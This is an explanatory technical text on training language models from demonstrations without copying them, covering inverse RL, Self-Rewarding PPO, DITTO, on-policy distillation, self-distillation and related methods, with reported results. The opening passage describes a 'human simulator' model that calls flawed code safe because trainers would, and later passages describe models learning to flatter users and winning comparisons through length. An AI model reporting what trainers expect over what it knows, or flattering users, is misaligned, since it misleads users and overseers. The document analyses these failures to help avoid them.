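Imitation can also fail when the model does only what a person would do. Suppose a model can recognise a security flaw that trainers usually overlook, and the demonstrations describe code with this flaw as safe. The model could learn to say what is true, or to say what a trainer would say. Burns and colleagues call the second outcome the "human simulator" failure, following theoretical work by Christiano and others in 2022. Christiano and others use the term "eliciting latent knowledge" for the task of getting a model to report what it knows, including things its trainers can't check.

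Both rules fit every demonstration in which the trainer was right. But when a trainer calls flawed code safe, the demonstration favours the human simulator, so more demonstrations of this kind make the problem worse. Mistakes that trainers share, as in the vote, do much more harm than random slips, because a model that simulates trainers can't predict random slips either.

The weak-to-strong results offer some hope, since larger students copied fewer errors and could learn to rely on their own predictions. Burns and colleagues also mention Wentworth's hypothesis that networks tend to form "natural abstractions", concepts that would be comparatively easy to draw out. If truth is one of them, a model might learn it before the details of human error. But a model that predicts people well also has a concept of what people would say, and imitation directly trains the model to use that concept.

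A developer can test whether a model has learned its trainers' mistakes by asking it questions that trainers usually get wrong but whose answers can be checked. For example, the developer could ask it to review code with a known flaw that most reviewers missed. If the model finds the flaw before the final imitation stage but calls the code safe afterwards, it has learned to answer as its trainers would.

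## Ways to learn from demonstrations without copying them

Some methods use the same demonstrations as SFT but don't train the model to reproduce the trainer's exact words. Each is designed to fix at least one fault of plain copying: compounding errors, forgetting, or too much attention to wording.

### Inferring a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from an expert's behaviour to a reward that the behaviour would maximise, and then trains a policy on that reward. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, adapted it to language models. They start with a model and a set of demonstrations, then alternate two steps:

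1. The model answers each demonstrated prompt, and a reward model learns to score the demonstration above the model's answer.
2. Reward training with a KL penalty makes the model's high-scoring answers more likely.

This method is RLHF without human labellers, because the demonstration is always treated as the better answer in a comparison. It produces a new policy and a reward model that can score answers to other prompts.

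Suppose a model gives three answers equal probability, and the only demonstration shows the third. SFT run to completion raises that answer's probability to 100%. If the inferred reward has to lie between 0 and 1, and β is 0.5, the best policy gives it 79% and each of the others 11%. Li and colleagues count this as an advantage, since a good pretrained model may have been right to give the other two some probability.

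Any policy π is the best one for the reward β log(π/π_ref), so a reward model with no limits can fit the demonstrations exactly as well as SFT does, and then leads to the same policy. An inferred reward helps only if the reward model is too simple or too restricted to fit every detail of the demonstrations. This fits Swamy and colleagues' argument that judges help when judging is easier to learn than writing.

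The measured gains were small. On a model with 7 billion parameters that had already been through SFT, a lower-compute version without a separate reward model raised the average score on six tests from 59.5% to 61.0%. ChatGPT wrote the conversations used as demonstrations. An earlier method, self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), reached the same average.

A reward model that learns to pick out the demonstrations may have learned only to tell the trainers' writing from the language model's. If trainers write "physician" and the language model writes "doctor", the reward model can separate their answers perfectly without any medical knowledge, and reward training will then teach the language model to write "physician". Sun and van der Schaar warn about this and propose taking the good examples from the model after SFT and the bad ones from the same model before SFT, so that fewer differences come from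 having two authors.

They tested this on requests for help, using a small Gemma model and demonstrations written by GPT-4. The fine-tuned model wrote many answers to each request, and they used the inferred reward to pick one. GPT-4 preferred the chosen answer to an ordinary SFT answer 93% of the time and preferred the SFT answer 3% of the time. But GPT-4 was judging answers chosen because they resembled the output of a model trained on GPT-4's writing, so a reward for sounding like GPT-4 could also have done well.

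If half the examples come from each version of the model, the odds that an answer came from the fine-tuned version are π_SFT(y|x)/π_0(y|x), where π_0 is the model before SFT. A perfect classifier would therefore give the score

r(x, y) = log( π_SFT(y|x) / π_0(y|x) )

In *Self-Rewarding PPO*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) compute this score from the two models, without a classifier. They first fine-tune a pretrained model on demonstrations. They then give the fine-tuned model new prompts, which don't need demonstrated answers, and use PPO to raise the score of its responses.

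This pushes the model further in whatever direction SFT had moved it. Here is an invented example with the three ramipril replies. β is 0.5, one of the values that Zhang and colleagues used, and the KL penalty is measured from the SFT model:

| Reply | Before SFT | After SFT | Best policy for the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with the warning | 5% | 20% | 53% |
| Careful, without the warning | 35% | 70% | 47% |
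| "Good news, you can stop" | 60% | 10% | 0.05% |

SFT made the reply with the warning four times as likely, a larger increase than for any other reply, so the second stage boosts that reply the most. The model ends up giving the warning more often than its trainers do. But if SFT had mainly taught the model to say "speak to your pharmacist", the second stage would have amplified that instead.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 326,000 demonstrations, some written by people and some by models. Self-Rewarding PPO then raised the model's average score on four kinds of test from 30.0% to 32.4%, while more passes of SFT lowered it to 24.2%. With Llama 3 8B, instruction-following improved from 28% to 41%, but accuracy on hard science questions answered with written reasoning fell from 26% to 18%.

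In one experiment, the SFT stage also included 9,000 answers by GPT-4. Self-Rewarding PPO then raised Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval from 14.3% to 23.5%, but the length-corrected win rate fell slightly, from 19.7% to 19.2%. The model seems to have won more comparisons mainly by writing longer answers.

Inferring a reward from the demonstrations addresses compounding error because the model trains on answers it wrote itself, and the KL penalty limits forgetting. But the inferred reward can still give too much weight to wording, as the imitation loss does.

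### Seven examples of one person's writing

*Demonstration ITerated Task Optimization*, or DITTO, also treats each demonstration as better than the model's own answer, but it is designed for fewer than ten demonstrations. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, wanted a model to write the way one particular person does. DITTO starts with a model that already follows instructions and works as follows:

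1. Fine-tune the model on the person's demonstrations, stopping before it has memorised them. Keep a copy as the reference model.
2. Have the current model write ten answers to each demonstrated prompt.
3. Form pairs in which the demonstration beats an answer by the model, or a recent answer beats one from an earlier round. In each batch, 70% of the pairs set a demonstration against a current answer, 20% set one against an older answer, and 10% compare two of the model's answers.
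4. Update the model with DPO, then return to step 2 with the new model.

The DPO loss for a pair is the reward-model loss from InstructGPT, with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the score:

−log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

Seven demonstrations give 70 new answers to compare in every round. Training takes about 15 minutes, compared with two for SFT.

Shaikh and colleagues tested DITTO on 20 authors, half of them students writing emails and blog posts and half journalists. Each model, a version of Mistral 7B, learned from seven texts. GPT-4 then judged which of two outputs sounded more like the author. In a separate study, 16 people wrote four emails each, often by heavily editing GPT-4's drafts, and later chose between outputs without knowing which method had produced them. These are the win rates against the other methods, in per cent:

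| Method | Students | Journalists | People in the user study |
|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 71.7 | 82.5 | 68.8 |
| SFT | 56.8 | 73.9 | 55.5 |
| GPT-4 with the demonstrations in its prompt | 63.9 | 53.7 | 51.6 |
| SPIN | 51.6 | 62.1 | Not tested |
| GPT-4 with a prompt the user wrote | Not tested | Not tested | 46.9 |
| GPT-4 without demonstrations | 31.9 | 19.4 | 27.3 |

When the researchers collected all the model's answers at the start instead of after each round, the win rate on the students' texts fell from 70% to 57%. Demonstrations were an efficient use of a person's time. One of the researchers wrote four demonstrations and judged 500 pairs of Mistral's answers, and training on the 500 judgements worked less well than using DITTO with the four demonstrations. Mistral's answers were all so unlike what this person wanted that choosing between them conveyed little.

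These tests measure style, which is what the users asked for, but they provide little evidence of whether DITTO would teach judgement. Models trained with DITTO can also still forget other skills. Some refused to write programs, answering "I have no idea how to write code." Shaikh and colleagues solved the problem by storing the changes in a small add-on to the network and switching it off for unrelated requests.

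After reward training, it becomes risky to assume that the demonstration is better than the model's own reply. In the earlier example, a reward-trained model included the warning about a swollen tongue in 79% of its replies. If the trainer's reply has no warning, most of the pairs will label the better reply as the worse one. SFT would at least not train the model directly against its own warning.

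### What it takes to exceed the demonstrator

Shaikh and colleagues prove that DITTO can outperform the person it learns from under a certain condition. Let r be the person's real reward, π* the best policy for it under the KL penalty, and π the policy that DITTO produces. J is the average reward minus the penalty, as before. The condition is that

J(π*) − β KL(π‖π*) + β KL(π‖π_ref)

is greater than the demonstrator's average reward. We have already seen that J(π) = J(π*) − β KL(π‖π*). Adding back the penalty, β KL(π‖π_ref), gives the average reward of π. The condition therefore just restates the conclusion, that the model earns more than the demonstrator. What it does make clear is that the demonstrator has to fall short of their own standard, and that the model has to get close to the best policy for that standard.

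Demonstrations alone don't show what the trainers wanted. In the earlier example with two answers, trainers pick the good answer 60% of the time. If the good answer's reward is really 1 and the bad answer's is 0, the best policy with β at 0.5 picks the good one 88% of the time, so a model could beat the trainers. But the trainers' choices fit equally well with a reward gap of only 0.2, where the best policy also picks the good answer 60% of the time. To do better than the trainers, a method has to treat the 40% of choices that went to the bad answer as mistakes.

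DITTO might do this for some features. If six of a person's seven emails are short and all the model's samples are long, the comparisons reward brevity, and the model may learn to be brief every time. However, the derivation assumes that nobody can earn a higher reward than the demonstrator. If that assumption is false, some pairs will be mislabeled once the model improves enough. The user study didn't settle the matter, because it compared the methods with one another, not with the participants' own emails.

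### A teacher that marks every word

On-policy distillation, which several laboratories now use to merge specialists, gives the model more detailed feedback on its own attempts. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), by an American AI company, describes a simple version that needs only a set of prompts, a student and a stronger teacher:

1. The student writes an answer.
2. The teacher reads the answer and computes the probability it would have given to each of the student's tokens.
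3. Each token's score is log π_teacher − log π_student.
4. A reinforcement learning update makes tokens with high scores more likely and tokens with low scores less likely.

The student learns to behave more like the teacher in situations the student gets itself into. Suppose the student writes "you should stop", having given "stop" a probability of 0.7, and the teacher gives it 0.01. The score is −4.2. If the student gives "doctor" 0.9 and the teacher gives it 0.5 because "physician" would do just as well, the score is only −0.6. SFT on answers with "physician" and "continue" in those places would have pushed "doctor" down harder than "stop". The teacher's probabilities show which differences matter less, which a single demonstration can't show.

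In one of Thinking Machines' examples, a question about ice cubes in a frying pan looks like arithmetic, but the right answer is zero because the ice melts. The student did the arithmetic. The teacher gave its lowest scores to the words that began the wrong line of reasoning. It barely penalized the wrong final answer, because that answer followed from the reasoning before it.

Thinking Machines started from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had been fine-tuned on 400,000 model-written solutions and scored 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps, using roughly 77,000 prompts. Thinking Machines estimates that SFT would have needed about two million prompts to reach 70%, assuming it kept improving at the same rate. In Alibaba's experiments with a model of this size, distillation reached 74.4% with 1,800 hours of processor time, and reward training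 reached 67.6% with 17,920 hours.

This method deals directly with compounding error and puts less weight on harmless wording. It doesn't help a developer whose only teachers are people, because a person can't state the probability of every word in someone else's answer.

### The same model with the answer in front of it

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found a way to turn an ordinary demonstration into a teacher. The student is the model given only the prompt x. The teacher is the same model given the prompt and the demonstration c, with an instruction to write a response of its own. For each demonstration, the algorithm does the following:

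1. The student answers the prompt once, without seeing the demonstration.
2. The teacher computes next-token probabilities at every position in the student's answer.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights move slowly towards the student's, so that the teacher improves too.

If the user asks about ramipril and the student writes "you should stop", a teacher that has read the trainer's reply will probably favour "continue". It can still put the rest of the advice in the model's usual words. The implied reward for an answer is

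r(x, y, c) = log( π(y|x, c) / π(y|x) )

This has the same form as the reward in Self-Rewarding PPO, but it compares the model with and without a demonstration in its prompt instead of before and after SFT.

The method assumes that a demonstration in the prompt is enough to make the model a good teacher. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on a task where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to choose the right software command. It succeeded 42% of the time without a demonstration and 100% of the time with one. The perfect score is unsurprising because the demonstration contained the right command, but the model's reasoning was also valid in all 50 answers the researchers read. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by SFT.

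They then trained models on chemistry, software commands and medical questions. Models learned each task better with self-distillation than with SFT, and it was the only method they tried that did so without a significant loss on six general tests. When they trained one model on all three tasks in turn, it kept its earlier skills with self-distillation, whereas with SFT it lost each skill once it moved on to the next. They also tried a repair proposed by Thinking Machines, SFT followed by on-policy distillation from the original model, but this restored only part of what the model had lost during SFT.

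The experiment closest to a final imitation stage used Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that already reasoned at length. The medical demonstrations, largely produced with another model, contained no reasoning:

| Training | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.2% | 4,612 |
| SFT | 23.5% | 3,273 |
| Self-distillation | 43.7% | 4,180 |

SFT made the model's answers shorter and less accurate. The self-distilled model learned from the same short answers but kept most of its reasoning, because its teacher also reasoned before answering. Nobody has shown that self-distillation works equally well with answers written by people, but it seems well suited to them because the model never has to reproduce their wording.

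The evidence on new facts is more mixed. The researchers had GPT-5 write questions and answers about natural disasters that happened after the model's pretraining. Self-distillation got 89% of new questions completely right, compared with 80% for SFT, and the gap was larger on questions that used the facts indirectly. But the teacher had both the source article and the answer in its prompt, while SFT trained only on the questions and answers. Self-distillation scored 75% when the teacher had only the article and lower when it had only the answer, so SFT did better when both methods had the same information.

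A teacher that has read the answer also has information the student lacks, like Gao's pharmacist, who could see the patient's record. The student sometimes began with phrases like "Based on the text..." when it had been given no text. Ignoring the loss on the first few tokens mostly stopped this, but the teacher still has the extra information. If a demonstration gives *Solo* as the title of a film the student has never come across, the teacher will favour naming it over "I don't know", and the student may learn to guess.

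SFT on the teacher's finished answers worked better than SFT on the demonstrations, but not as well as training on the student's own attempts. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar result in programming, where the model learned less and forgot more with SFT on the teacher's successful answers than with the on-policy version. Earlier, *RL's Razor* had found that SFT could match reward training if the training text came from a suitable model. The results probably differ because the teachers in the first two comparisons wrote with information the student didn't have. According to *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), earlier theories of self-distillation left open how such information affects what the student learns.

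Self-distillation takes about four times as long as SFT, and it needs a capable model. On the chemistry questions, it scored below SFT when the model had 3 billion parameters, but 4 points above it at 7 billion and 7 points above it at 14 billion. It is also poor at changing a model's behaviour radically, such as teaching a model that answers immediately to reason first. That may limit its use for correcting bad habits. A model that has learned to flatter would be its own teacher, and might treat a careful reply about ramipril as advice for that one question.

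### Keeping the reward, or staying close to the old model

Fu and colleagues, who found that SFT removed most of what a model had learned from earlier reward training, proposed doing both at once. Their method, SRFT, uses mathematics problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. At each step the model writes several attempts, and an automatic checker scores them. The loss combines imitation of R1's solution with reward training on both that solution and the model's attempts. The weight on imitation falls exponentially as the model's entropy rises, so that demonstrations disturb the model less when it is already uncertain. The weight on the model's successful attempts rises with entropy.

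SRFT averaged 59.1% on five mathematics tests, compared with 54.3% for SFT and about 50% for the best method that used rewards alone. Its lead over SFT is smaller than the difference between two SFT results in the same paper, so it is less certain than its lead over the reward-only method. SRFT reduces compounding error by training on the model's own attempts, and the reward keeps reinforcing skills that imitation might erase. But the imitation part of the loss still covers every word of a demonstration. The method also requires a reward that the developer trusts. If the original reward came from users' clicks, keeping it in the loss would continue to train the model to flatter users.

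Anchored SFT, from Zhu and colleagues, needs no reward. It combines dynamic fine-tuning with the KL penalty that fixed its poor results on 10,000 medical demonstrations. The penalty limits forgetting. The token weights keep unusual wording from dominating, but they also weaken the correction when the model is confidently wrong. All the training text still comes from the demonstrations, so compounding error remains. When Shenfeld and colleagues tested dynamic fine-tuning without the penalty, the model forgot less than with SFT, but still noticeably.

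A developer can also keep a model close to its earlier behavior by mixing its own earlier answers into the demonstrations. Thinking Machines did this while teaching Qwen3-8B about the company's internal documents. Chat answers sampled from Qwen3-8B itself preserved its conversational ability better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B. However, Qwen3-32B got worse at following instructions when the company fine-tuned it on a fixed set of its own outputs. Random variation in the training steps changes the model slightly, and from then on the fixed set is off-policy.

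When SFT uses equal numbers of trainers' replies and the model's own replies to the same prompts, its target is the average of the two. In the ramipril example, trainers include the warning 20% of the time and the reward-trained model 79%, so the target is about 50%, and the drop is half what it would be under plain SFT. Mixing preserves bad habits to the same degree. If training on clicks has raised the "Good news" reply to 94%, and trainers give it 10% of the time, the target is 52%. A developer who wants to remove only the flattery should therefore include the model's own replies on subjects where it already behaves well, and use only trainers' replies on subjects where it flatters.
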